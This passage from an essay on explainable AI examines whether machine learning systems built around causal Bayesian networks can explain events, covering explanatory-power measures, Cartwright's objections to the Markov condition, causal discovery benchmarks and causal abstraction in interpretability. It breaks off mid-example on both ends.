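(P(h | e) − P(h | not e)) / (P(h | e) + P(h | not e))

The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if h and e are independent. They prove that it is the only measure that satisfies seven conditions. Three of these conditions are that greater statistical relevance means greater power, that adding an irrelevant claim to the hypothesis doesn't change its power, and that the power of h to explain "not e" is the negative of its power to explain e.

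For rain and the wet pavement, P(h | e) is 0.45 and P(h | not e) is 0, because a dry pavement rules out rain. The measure is therefore 0.45 / 0.45 = 1. The sprinkler also scores 1, as does any hypothesis that guarantees the fact. Rain and the sprinkler tie, even though the sprinkler is more probable, because the score measures how well a hypothesis would explain the fact if it were true.

If trees shelter the pavement so that rain wets it only 90% of the time, P(rain | wet) becomes 0.437 and P(rain | dry) becomes 0.024. Rain then scores 0.89, while the sprinkler still scores 1.

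Adding an unrelated fact to what needs explaining lowers the score. Rain explains "the pavement is wet and a coin landed heads" only to degree 0.56, which is reasonable, since rain doesn't affect the coin. Some older measures, such as the logarithm of P(e | h) / P(e), would leave rain's score unchanged. Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori have proposed a rival measure, and Schupbach and Sprenger have defended theirs against it, partly with experiments on people's judgments.

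The formula contains no causal information. If we take the rain as the fact to be explained and the wet pavement as the hypothesis, it gives (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) = 0.54, a fairly high score, even though wet pavement does not explain rain. Schupbach and Sprenger avoid this problem by applying the measure only to hypotheses that we already know to be explanatory, but something else then has to identify those hypotheses. A causal graph can do this.

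### From a causal graph to an explainable system

These accounts disagree about which explanation is best, but the causal ones all draw on information that a causal network contains. This suggests an argument that a machine learning system built around such a network would be explainable:

1. The system contains a causal Bayesian network of its subject, and the arrows and probabilities are correct.
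2. The system makes its predictions by calculating with that network.
3. To explain an event is to identify its causes and show how it would have been different if they had been different.
4. A correct causal network, with equations where necessary, provides this information about the events it models.
5. People can understand the information in that form.
6. Therefore, the system can explain to people both the events it models and its own predictions.

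The lung disease example shows why the conclusion is attractive. The system could explain its prediction of disease by saying that stained fingers are evidence of smoking, which causes disease. To explain why the patient is ill, it could cite the smoking and leave out the fingers. It could also estimate what the patient's risk would have been if he had never smoked. A relevance map of an ordinary network might highlight the fingers for all three questions.

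The most secure premise is that a correct network provides the information, because the rule for interventions and the three-step calculation show how to extract it. Questions about a single past event require the equations, since probability tables alone do not always determine what would have happened to this patient.

The premise about human understanding also has some support. Danks and Glymour (2007) reported that a growing number of psychologists had adopted causal Bayesian networks as an account of how people reason about causes. If those psychologists are right, a small network with familiar variables would present causes roughly as people already think about them. There is less reason to expect this of a network with thousands of variables, or with variables that have no everyday names.

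Engineers can design the system to calculate with the causal Bayesian network. If a neural network made the predictions instead, and someone added a causal graph afterwards as an illustration, the graph might describe the disease correctly but misdescribe how the system reached its answer.

Explanations from a causal Bayesian network depend on the premises that the arrows are correct and that showing what would have been different is enough to explain an outcome. Calculation cannot establish either premise, so a critic can accept all the mathematics and still reject either one.

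## Objections to reading causes from probabilities

A system can explain events with a causal Bayesian network whose arrows an expert has drawn, but many researchers hope to learn the arrows from data. That works only if the right arrows can be inferred from probabilities.

Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as resting on two bridge principles: correlated variables are causally connected, and uncorrelated variables are not. Critics have offered counterexamples to both. Even where both principles hold, several causal graphs may fit the same data.

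### Several graphs for one distribution

The earlier point about a disease and its symptom holds for any two variables, because we can factorize their joint distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The joint probability of X and Y can be written as P(X)P(Y|X), which matches a graph with an arrow from X to Y, or as P(Y)P(X|Y), which matches a graph with an arrow from Y to X. Suppose 25% of people smoke, and 60% of smokers and 4% of nonsmokers have stained fingers. A graph with an arrow from smoking to stains uses these three numbers. The reverse graph uses three others: 18% of people have stained fingers, about 83% of those people smoke, and about 12% of people with clean fingers smoke. Both graphs give the same probabilities: 0.15 that a person smokes and has stained fingers, 0.10 that they smoke and have clean fingers, 0.03 that they don't smoke and have stained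 fingers, and 0.72 that they don't smoke and have clean fingers.

The two graphs predict different effects from an intervention. If everybody wore gloves that kept their fingers clean, 25% would still smoke according to the first graph, but only 12% according to the second. A third graph, in which some hidden factor causes both smoking and stains, could fit the same four numbers.

More observations of the same kind do not help distinguish the two graphs, because both give the data the same likelihood. If the priors on their tables match, a Bayesian who starts with even odds between the graphs will still have even odds after a million observations. The weight attached to an always-black pixel kept its prior distribution for the same reason.

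Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. Without hidden causes, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a variable with arrows from two others that have no arrow between them. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C are therefore equivalent. The collider A → B ← C is the only graph in its class, because it makes A and C independent until we learn B. Three variables allow 25 graphs in 11 equivalence classes, and four allow 543 graphs in 185 classes. Observation can rule out many graphs but often leaves more than one.

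### Choosing the simpler graph

The pavement example contains a collider, which makes it a favorable case for learning from observation. We now add a fourth variable, whether the pavement is slippery, and make the wetting less reliable. Rain and the sprinkler are still independent, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The pavement is wet with probability 0.99 if both occur, 0.9 if only one does and 0.05 if neither does. Whether it is slippery depends only on whether it is wet.

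A standard procedure for building a Bayesian network takes the variables in some order and draws arrows to each one from the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. If we take rain first, then the sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness, we get the graph we expect. If we take wetness first, then the sprinkler, slipperiness and rain, the arrows run from wetness to the other three variables and from the sprinkler to rain.

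As with three variables, both graphs reproduce every probability exactly but imply different effects of interventions. The procedure draws arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, so the person who chooses the order also determines the direction of the arrows.

A common reply is that the true graph is simpler. Its tables need eight numbers, while those of the second graph need nine, and the marginal likelihood penalizes the extra number. With a uniform prior on every table entry and 10,000 days whose frequencies match the probabilities exactly, the marginal likelihood of the true graph is about 27 times that of the second. A graph that lacks a necessary arrow does far worse, because its disadvantage in bits grows in proportion to the number of days, while the penalty for an unnecessary arrow grows only with the logarithm of that number.

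This reply shows that observations alone can favor a direction, but the result depends on the prior. If the pavement is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on, as in the original example, the same calculation favors the wrong graph by about nine to one. The true graph then has four entries for wetness that are all 0 or 1, and a uniform prior gives little probability to such extreme values. The wrong graph has only three extreme entries, plus one that is never used because the pavement is never dry with the sprinkler on. A prior that gave more probability to values near 0 and 1 could correct this, but someone would have to choose it.

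Simplicity also cannot help us choose between equivalent graphs, such as the two for smoking and stains, which both need three numbers. The true graph may not be simple either. If a gardener tends to leave the sprinkler off on rainy days, it needs an arrow from rain to the sprinkler. Rain, the sprinkler and wetness are then all directly connected, and the graph that starts with wetness is equivalent to the true one.

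### Data from varied circumstances

Another reply is that scientists rarely study a system under one fixed set of conditions. On some days a tarp covers the pavement, and on others the sprinkler is broken. A causal graph is useful because it needs few changes to describe all these days.

Suppose that on tarp days the pavement is wet with probability 0.05 whatever the weather. In the true graph, only the table for wetness changes. In the graph that starts with wetness, the probability that the sprinkler is on when the pavement is dry rises from 0.04 to 0.30, and the probability of rain when the pavement is dry and the sprinkler is off rises from 0.03 to 0.20. The true graph therefore describes the two kinds of day more compactly.

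This argument can distinguish between equivalent graphs, which counting table entries cannot do. If a tax cuts smoking from 25% to 15%, the share of smokers with stained fingers should stay at 60%, while the share of people with stained fingers who smoke should fall from 83% to 73%. Only the smoking table changes in the graph with an arrow from smoking to stains, whereas both tables change in the graph with the arrow reversed.

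The inference still needs the causal assumption that the change affected only one mechanism. If people put the tarp out when rain is forecast, days with the tarp out will also be rainier. Someone who overlooked this could conclude that tarps cause rain.

### Spohn's thesis and Cartwright's reply

In *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence* (2001), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defines direct causal dependence by probabilities, rather than treating them only as evidence of causes. He orders the variables in time. A variable then depends directly on the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of all the other earlier ones.

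Temporal order settles the direction of causation, so stains cannot cause the smoking that preceded them. But temporal order does not solve the problem of missing variables. If we consider only a barometer reading and a later storm, Spohn's definition counts the reading as a cause of the storm. Once we add air pressure, the reading no longer counts as a cause. Spohn accepts that his definition depends on which variables are chosen, and he removes this dependence by appealing to a network of all the variables needed to describe reality completely. He admits that this network is ill-defined and speculative.

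Spohn argues for the thesis from a pattern in the work of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who leave causation undefined and argue that it usually obeys the Markov condition. Whenever somebody offers a causal graph that violates the condition, the three find a more detailed graph that satisfies it. Spohn thinks it incredible that they succeed every time by chance. He concludes that fitting into such a graph is what we mean by causal dependence, at least as far as we can know about it.

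Spohn also writes that his thesis "would simply be wrong" if it were perfectly normal for common causes not to screen off their effects from each other. A common cause screens off its effects if they are independent once we know whether the cause occurred.

In *What Is Wrong With Bayes Nets?* (2001), written in response to Spohn's paper, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that such causes are normal. She agrees that probability is a guide to causality but denies that it is a very sure one. She acknowledges that almost all of her objections were already well known.

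### The chemical factory

Cartwright's best-known counterexample is a factory that makes a chemical by an unreliable process. When the process runs, it produces the chemical with probability 0.8, and it produces a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. The process causes both, and neither causes the other. The Markov condition then requires the two to be independent on days when the process runs:

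| Result of a run | Probability under the Markov condition | Probability in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Chemical only | 0.16 | 0 |
| Pollutant only | 0.16 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A network fitted to the factory's records needs another arrow to match the last column. For example, arrows from the process to the chemical and from the chemical to the pollutant would fit perfectly. But an engineer who trusted that graph would expect to prevent the pollution by stopping the chemical from forming in its tank, and according to Cartwright's description, that would not affect the pollutant.

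*A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (Gebharter and Retzlaff, 2018) reviews the usual replies. One is that the example leaves out an intermediate event, the firing of the process. Running the factory causes a firing with probability 0.8, and a firing always produces both substances. Given a firing, each substance has a probability of 1, so the probability of both is 1 × 1 = 1 and the Markov condition holds. Cartwright answered in 2002 that she had never assumed any such event, and that chance may produce the two substances directly.

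A second, hidden cause linking the two substances is implausible. Gerhard Schurz has pointed out that such a cause should correlate them even when the factory is idle, which does not happen. It is also implausible that one substance causes the other, since they appear at the same time and pouring the chemical into its tank does not put pollutant in the other tank.

Clark Glymour objected that this factory exists "nowhere" and that little follows from a fictional machine. Gebharter and Retzlaff reply that no scientific evidence excludes common causes of this kind, and they offer less artificial cases. Suppose a ten-kilogram stone on a mountaintop splits, and its two parts fall down opposite sides. If one part weighs four kilograms, the other must weigh six, however much we knew about the stone beforehand. They argue that the common cause triggers a further, non-causal dependence, which in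 this case arises because the masses of the parts must add up to ten kilograms. They would add this dependence to the model and keep the Markov condition, whereas Schurz would weaken the condition.

The stone example seems to me less of a problem than it looks, because the place where the stone cracked determines both masses and could serve as the finer variable. Entangled photons are a harder case, because their measured results can remain correlated given the quantum state and the detector settings, and on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics no finer description of the source removes the correlation. Spirtes and his colleagues do not claim that the Markov condition holds everywhere, and Spohn sets quantum entanglement aside.

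A system that learns from records can use a finer description only if the records contain it. If the factory logs only its running times and the contents of its tanks, the firing is a hidden variable and the arrows in the fitted causal graph will be wrong, even if Cartwright's opponents are right about the chemistry.

### The defense through interventions

Hausman and Woodward (1999) give a more general defense in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. They argue that the condition is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so that nobody can give up one without the other.

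The argument is roughly that if X does not cause Y, the two must be independent once everything that causes X is held fixed, which is what the Markov condition requires. Any variation left in X comes from chance or from outside the system, so it works like an intervention on X. If Y still varied along with X, that would be the kind of evidence an experiment provides when X does cause Y.

In Cartwright's factory, chance decides whether a run yields the chemical, but the same chance event also decides whether it yields the pollutant. It therefore does not act on the chemical alone, as an intervention would. The argument seems to need a separate source of chance for each variable, which the factory lacks.

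In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged that Cartwright's comments had exposed gaps in their argument and rebuilt it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argued that violations of the causal Markov condition conflict with widely shared expectations, such as the expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that their proof is invalid. On her reading, its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, and does not concern using causes to manipulate effects.

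The defense gives good reason to expect the Markov condition to hold in systems whose parts we can adjust separately, such as most machines, but less reason to expect it to hold for two products of one reaction.

### Causes that cancel

The other bridge principle, that uncorrelated variables have no causal connection, depends on faithfulness. Germund Hesslow gave the standard counterexample in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis.

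Suppose the risk of thrombosis is 1 in 10,000 for women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill, and that pregnancy adds 4 in 10,000 and the pill adds 2. If half the women who do not take the pill become pregnant, and none of those who take it do, the average risk is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 in 10,000 without the pill and 1 + 2 = 3 in 10,000 with it. The pill and thrombosis are then uncorrelated, although the pill raises the risk directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. Among women who are not pregnant, the risk is 3 in 10,000 with the pill and 1 in 10,000 without it. But many causal discovery algorithms begin by deleting the arrow between any two uncorrelated variables, so they would never make that comparison.

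Defenders reply that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If 45% of the women became pregnant instead of 50%, the risk without the pill would be 2.8 in 10,000 and the correlation would reappear. This is correct for unlimited data, but with real data, near-cancellation can also hide the correlation. A study would need about 11 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2.8 and 3 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance threshold.

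Causal effects can also cancel by design. A good thermostat makes the heating burn more fuel on cold days, which keeps the room at the same temperature. The outdoor temperature and the heating both affect the room's temperature, yet neither may correlate with it. Faithfulness is therefore a poor assumption for regulated systems, which include most living bodies.

### Series that rise together

Elliott Sober's example shows the opposite problem, a correlation without a causal link. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the years, so they are correlated. But neither causes the other, and they need not share a relevant cause.

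Here is a small invented version:

| Year | Sea level | Bread price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 13 | 24 |
| 4 | 14 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 26 |

The correlation between the sea level and price columns is 0.97. The usual reply is that this does not measure the kind of probabilistic dependence the Markov condition is about, because the distribution shifts over time and successive years are therefore not repeated draws from it. The yearly increases are 1, 2, 1 and 2 for the sea level and 2, 2, 1 and 1 for the price, and the correlation between them is exactly zero.

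I find this reply convincing as a defense of the principle, but in practice an analyst must recognize a trend and remove it before fitting any graph. Trends are not always this obvious. Hospital records collected over ten years may reflect a new scanner, an aging population and a change in billing codes, all of which can make unrelated variables move together.

### False claims or limited methods

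*Nancy Cartwright and Bayes Net Methods* (Glymour, 2007) reviews the book in which Cartwright collected many of these criticisms. Glymour concludes that all her critical claims are "false or at best fractionally true" and that she seems not to know the literature she attacks.

An earlier reply by Glymour shows what he has in mind. It opens with an idea that Charles Spearman developed for intelligence tests. If four measured variables share one hidden cause, have no other connections and depend on it linearly, their correlations must satisfy

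r₁₂ r₃₄ = r₁₃ r₂₄ = r₁₄ r₂₃

For example, if the four correlate with the hidden cause at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each product is about 0.30. A hidden cause can therefore imply a pattern that data could contradict. Researchers had worked on hidden causes for decades, so the charge that they simply assumed them away is unfair. But such a test has its own assumptions, here linearity and no other connections, and it does not resolve the problem in the factory example.

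Cartwright has since clarified that she does not reject these methods altogether. She holds that almost all the main accounts of causation are good for specific purposes in specific kinds of systems, and that their proponents go wrong when they treat one as universal. On this reading, she and Glymour disagree less about the mathematics than about how many systems meet its conditions.

The methods work well for some purposes. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* describes a medical advice system that interpreted evidence about the lumen, the open channel inside an organ. A version based purely on logic was right in 39% of cases, and a Bayesian network was right in over 90%. But this comparison tests what the network infers from observations, and a network with some of its arrows reversed could do equally well.

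In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), the statistician Philip Dawid warns against assuming that a directed acyclic graph (DAG) that represents probabilities well also represents causes. A graph has no causal meaning until someone specifies how to interpret it. Dawid asks researchers to separate formal causal language from intuitive causal assumptions, and to justify those assumptions more explicitly than they usually do.

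Dawid's approach adds a variable for the regime, which records whether we merely observe a system or intervene in it. In the smoking example, the regime would be "fingers left alone" or "gloves for everyone." Saying that stains do not cause smoking then means that the rate of smoking is the same in both regimes. Checking this requires data from both. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, finds Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with causal graphs, so one can accept the warning and still use the graphs.

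### What can identify a graph

A learned system needs more than probabilities to identify causes. Knowledge of time order rules out many causal arrows, as in Spohn's account. Colliders determine the direction of some others, if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold and no hidden variable interferes.

Assuming that the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise can reveal which variable is the cause. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus an independent error with the same distribution. The best linear rule for predicting X from Y is X = Y/2. If Y is 2, X must be 1 and the rule is exactly right. If Y is 0, X may be −1, 0 or 1, so the rule can be wrong by 1. The prediction error therefore depends on Y, which violates the assumption and rules out Y as the cause. If X and the original error both followed bell curves, the errors would be independent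 in both directions, and this test could not identify the cause.

An experiment needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. If we gave gloves to 100 randomly chosen people, the first graph would predict about 25 smokers and the second about 12. The experimenter must still assume that the gloves affect smoking only through the state of the fingers, but some smokers might well quit because gloves make it awkward to hold a cigarette.

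If no experiment is possible, a Bayesian can compute a posterior over graphs and average their answers. As with the relevance maps for the horse, the average may match none of the candidates. If the two graphs are equally probable, the average puts smoking with gloves at about 19%, which is wrong under both. Reporting both answers and stating that the data do not decide between them is more informative.

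### Tests with known answers

The accuracy of causal discovery is hard to measure because the true causal graph is seldom known. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) calls the scarcity of real data with known causes a fundamental challenge.

Many tests therefore use networks that experts have written down. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists the most common ones, such as ASIA, with 8 variables for diagnosing lung disease, and ALARM, with 37 for monitoring patients in intensive care. Researchers draw artificial data from such a network and check whether an algorithm recovers its arrows. This can expose a bad algorithm, but it cannot test Cartwright's objections, because data drawn from a Bayesian network satisfy the Markov condition by construction.

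Even in simulations, a summary score can make a result look better than it is. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) tested five algorithms on simulated brain scans with known causes. All five found every true link. The best two produced graphs just one change away from the correct one and wrongly reported about 3% of the links that did not exist, yet half of the links they reported were false. Both percentages can be correct because a sparse graph has many possible links and few real ones. Someone who reads an explanation from the graph sees only the reported links, so the share of those that are false matters more to them.

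*CausalArena* (2026) compared discovery methods on artificial data and on 13 real data sets with published graphs. Seven of the real data sets included interventions. The ranking of methods on the artificial data did not carry over to the real data, so a developer who picks the method that did best on artificial data may pick the wrong one for a hospital or a factory.

The published graphs are also uncertain. One of the 13 data sets is the Sachs network of 11 proteins in human cells, long popular because it includes data from interventions. The survey lists it among the benchmarks with known structure, but *CausalArena* cautions that experts or earlier experiments suggested these graphs and that nobody has independently verified them as the unique truth. When an algorithm disagrees with such a graph, either one may be wrong.

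*FoundCause* (2026) tests a model trained to discover causes on 14 benchmarks with up to 46 variables. The benchmarks include expert-written networks such as ASIA as well as real measurements from the Sachs protein data and a Causal Chamber, so a good average would not necessarily mean good results on the real systems. Causal Chambers are laboratory devices, such as a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, in which a computer can set the variables directly. They come closest to a fair test because their builders know how the parts affect one another, and anyone who doubts a causal link can intervene to check it.

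## Objections that a correct causal graph may not explain

Even if all the arrows and probabilities in a causal Bayesian network are correct, the argument that a system built around it can explain events depends on a philosophical premise. The premise is that we explain an event once we identify its causes and show how it would have been different if they had been different. Philosophers and psychologists have objected to this premise on several grounds, and researchers studying how trained neural networks work have run into similar problems.

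### How a cause produces its effect

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it works until 1971. It blocks the production of prostaglandins, which make nerves more sensitive to pain. For the seventy years in between, a causal graph with an arrow from aspirin to pain relief was correct, and anyone could use it to predict what a tablet would do, but it didn't explain why aspirin relieves pain.

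Philosophers known as mechanists conclude that such an arrow does not explain the effect. In an influential 2000 article, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organized. An arrow with a probability table gives only the probability of the effect for each value of the cause, and very different mechanisms can share the same table.

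*From Causation to Explanation and Back* (Cartwright, 2002) discusses at length a hard case from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Somebody puts one of two radioactive elements into a box, choosing at random with even odds. The strong element decays with probability 0.9 and the weak one with probability 0.1, so the probability of a decay is 0.5. Learning that the box holds the weak element lowers this to 0.1. But if a decay then occurs, the weak element certainly explains it.

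Now suppose the two elements are equally likely to decay. The probability of a decay is then the same whichever one is in the box, so a graph with the variables "which element" and "decay" needs no arrow between them. The graph is correct to imply that swapping the elements would not have changed the probability, but it does not connect the decay to the element that decayed.

The best reply is to use more detailed variables. If the graph has a separate variable for the presence of each element, both variables have arrows to the decay, and taking the element out of the box without replacing it would have prevented the decay. Similarly, one can replace the arrow from aspirin to pain relief with a chain through the prostaglandins. This reply mostly succeeds, because much of what mechanists ask for can be written as a larger graph.

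However, choosing the extra variables requires knowing roughly how the causes operate. Cartwright thinks we need such knowledge even to test a causal claim. Suppose we suspect that drought makes a forest ready to burn once something ignites it. The right test is to keep the forest dry and vary the sparks, whereas the usual advice would be to vary the dryness and look for fires.

Knowing that aspirin blocks prostaglandins gives us a reason to expect other drugs that block them to relieve pain too, which the arrow from aspirin to pain relief does not. Extra detail can also show which of two possible causes was responsible on a particular occasion. If two fires are approaching a house and either would destroy it, a graph with an arrow from each fire does not show which one did. Cartwright points out that general accounts of causal relevance give no criteria for such cases. Adding each fire's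 arrival time would settle this one.

### Scarlet or red

In an example Stephen Yablo used in 1992, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet card and pecks at it. "Because the card was red" seems to explain the peck better than "because the card was scarlet", although both statements are true.

Suppose that a pigeon pecks at red cards and ignores all others, and that of 100 cards, 10 are scarlet, 10 are crimson and 80 are blue. A graph with the variable "red or not" gives a probability of pecking of 1 for red cards and 0 for the others. A graph with the variable "scarlet or not" gives 1 for scarlet cards and 10/90, or about 0.11, for the others. Both sets of probabilities are accurate for these cards. But the second graph gives only an average for what the pigeon would have done had the card not been scarlet, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card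 and ignored a blue one.

Yablo argues that a good cause is proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough to produce the effect and no unnecessary detail. Woodward has proposed more general criteria for choosing variables, including that interventions on them should have unambiguous effects. Total cholesterol, a standard example, fails this test because it is the sum of a harmful kind and a kind long thought to be protective. If one unit of the harmful kind raises a risk score by 1 and one unit of the protective kind lowers it by 1, then adding 20 units of cholesterol could change the score by anything from −20 to 20.

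There is a fairly good reply to the pigeon example, because we can calculate which distinctions matter. Two values x and x′ of a cause can be merged without loss if

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x′)) for every value y of the effect

If we start with every possible shade, this rule merges all the reds into one group and all the other shades into another, which gives Yablo's answer. But the grouping depends on the effect. A printer who wants to know why the scarlet ink has run out must distinguish scarlet from crimson. A large graph with many effects may therefore have no single best set of variables, and somebody has to choose the level of detail for each question.

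Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, argues that the standards for a good explanation also conflict with one another. On Woodward and Hitchcock's account of explanatory depth, roughly, explanations are better if they answer more questions about what would have been different. Marcellesi holds that depth in this sense is just predictive power, and that it conflicts with proportionality. In the pigeon example, a conflict could arise because a table with a row for every shade answers more questions than "red or not", but nearly all the extra answers are the same.

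Marcellesi also argues that explaining an event takes more than describing the results of hypothetical experiments, because such descriptions can include irrelevant factors. In an old example, a magician puts salt under a spell. If the cause variable is "add enchanted salt or add nothing", the graph correctly predicts that the water will taste salty only in the first case, even though the spell is irrelevant. Varying the salt and the spell separately solves the problem here, because nobody believes in the spell. In a medical record, it may be much less obvious that a variable combines an active ingredient with an inactive one.

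### Explanations that are not causal

The city of Königsberg once had seven bridges connecting four areas of land. People wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once, and nobody managed it. In 1736 Leonhard Euler showed why. Whenever a walker passes through an area, they use two of its bridges, one to enter and one to leave, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg one area had five bridges and the other three had three each, so all four numbers were odd and the walk was impossible.

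The philosopher Marc Lange argues that Euler's explanation is mathematical rather than causal. A causal graph could include each walker's decisions and the resulting route, and it would correctly predict failure whatever the walker decided. Checking all 5,040 orders in which to cross the seven bridges would establish that every attempt fails, but Euler's argument also shows why, without mentioning the causes of any walker's route.

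Defenders of causal explanation can reply that the layout of the bridges is a cause. If the city had built an eighth bridge between any two of the four areas, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible. This reply shows what would have made a difference, and it explains why walkers failed in Königsberg and could have succeeded elsewhere. It is weaker on the link between the layout and the failure, because that link is a theorem, which no intervention could change.

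Science has other explanations of this kind. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which is one reason people give for believing Newton's. According to Cartwright, accounts that equate explanation with causal relevance cannot handle such cases, although philosophers still want an account of them.

This limitation may rarely matter for a system that diagnoses patients, but it matters more for one that schedules their nurses. Suppose a ward has eleven shifts to fill and five nurses who can each work at most two. No schedule works because the nurses can cover only ten shifts. A causal account of how the software searched through thousands of schedules would be true, but the ward manager would not learn from it what was wrong.

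### Whose question it is

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the right answer depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Often the question includes an unstated contrast. To see how much this can matter, take a patient who smoked, worked with asbestos and now has a lung disease, and suppose the risks are as follows:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
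|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1% | 5% |
| Smokes | 10% | 40% |

The patient's brother also smokes but is healthy, and asks why only one of them became ill. The answer is asbestos, which raised the patient's risk from 10% to 40%. A colleague who worked with asbestos but never smoked asks the same question. For the colleague, the answer is smoking, which raised the patient's risk from 5% to 40%. Both answers come from the same table, but neither would help the other person, who shares that risk factor with the patient.

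In 2019, Tim Miller reviewed research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for AI developers. He found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes selected from many, find causes more helpful than probabilities, and treat explaining as a kind of conversation. An event in a correct graph with a thousand variables could easily have several hundred direct and indirect causes, so on this evidence a printout of the graph would fail as an explanation for almost anyone.

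The best reply is that a separate procedure can select the explanation from the graph. As the table shows, it might look for causes that differ between the two cases and check which of them, if changed, would most alter the outcome. Harding and colleagues similarly propose choosing causes by their usefulness to the listener. This approach is reasonable, but the graph doesn't contain the listener's question, so the system has to ask for the contrast or guess it. If it guesses wrong, the explanation will be true but won't answer the listener's question.

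Van Fraassen drew the more radical conclusion that even the direction of explanation depends on context. Normally the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. But he imagined a tower whose owner chose its height so that its shadow would fall on a particular spot. In that case the shadow seems to explain the height. The example is less damaging than it looks, because the owner's plan for the shadow determined the height, and the plan came before the tower.

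Cartwright also says we have no good account of when a false model provides understanding, though scientists often say that they understand something better because of a model they know to be false. Thomas Schelling, for example, modeled people who want most of their neighbors to be like themselves but do not want complete segregation, and complete segregation resulted anyway. The model does not describe how any real city became segregated, yet we seem to learn something from it about how segregation could arise without open discrimination.

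A correct causal graph may not be enough to make a system explainable. To explain something with a thousand-variable graph, a system would have to leave out most of the variables, and the shortened explanation would often be false if taken literally. Its value to the listener would then depend on how well someone chose the simplification, as well as on the accuracy of the graph.

### Models that fit behavior

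Psychologists have long disputed whether a model that predicts behavior also explains it. Danks and Glymour described the growing use of causal Bayesian networks as an account of human reasoning. This use is part of a larger movement that models perception, learning and judgment as Bayesian inference.

Suppose a person judges the width of a block by looking at it and feeling it. Sight suggests 50 millimeters with a variance of 1, and touch suggests 56 with a variance of 4. If all widths are equally probable beforehand, the best combined estimate weights each value by the inverse of its variance:

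(50/1 + 56/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 51.2

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that people's judgments in a task of this kind came close to the Bayesian prediction. But someone could make the same judgments without representing any probabilities, for example by learning through trial and error to trust sight about four times as much as touch.

In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized work that explains behavior only by showing that it is rational, with little attention to mental processes or measurements of the environment. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that many Bayesian models are "just-so stories", because researchers can choose the prior and the likelihood after seeing the data. For example, if people answered 53 instead of the block's 51.2, a researcher could make 53 the optimal answer by choosing a prior centered on 60 with a variance of about 3.1.

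Thomas Griffiths and other defenders replied in 2012 that Bayesian models are mainly hypotheses about what problem the mind is solving and what a good solution would be, and that researchers can test them. For example, they can estimate the prior in one task and use it to predict behavior in another, or measure how wide real blocks tend to be. A prior that passes such tests is no longer a free choice. But these defenders concede that a good fit does not by itself reveal the process behind the behavior.

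Matteo Colombo and Stephan Hartmann take a middle position that seems right. They agree that Bayesian models unify many findings but point out that unification need not reveal anything about a mechanism. It can still narrow the search for one. For example, if people weight sight and touch by their reliability, something in the brain must respond to reliability, and neuroscientists can look for it.

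Designers avoid this problem when they build a system to calculate with a causal graph, because they know what produces its answers. With a neural network that learned its task from examples, they have to find out what produces the answers.

### When a simple model describes a network

In one sense, a neural network comes with a perfect causal graph. Each unit's activation depends on those of earlier units by a known formula, and researchers can set any activation to any value and observe the effect. But people learn little from a diagram of 30 million weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one.

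Researchers therefore look for a much simpler causal model that describes what the network does. Causal abstraction is a test of whether they have found one. It requires that interventions on the network and on the simple model have matching effects. In symbols, for every permitted intervention i on the network L,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here H is the simple model, ω(i) is the intervention on H that corresponds to i, and τ translates the state of the network into values of the variables in H. Intervening on the network and then translating the result with τ should give the same values as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out on H.

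*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a worked example, slightly simplified here. The inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are each 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) both contain equal values or both contain different values. The answer is yes for 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, and no for 1, 1, 0, 1, where only the first does. A natural algorithm sets a variable B₁ to whether the first pair matches and a variable B₂ to whether the second does, then checks whether B₁ equals B₂.

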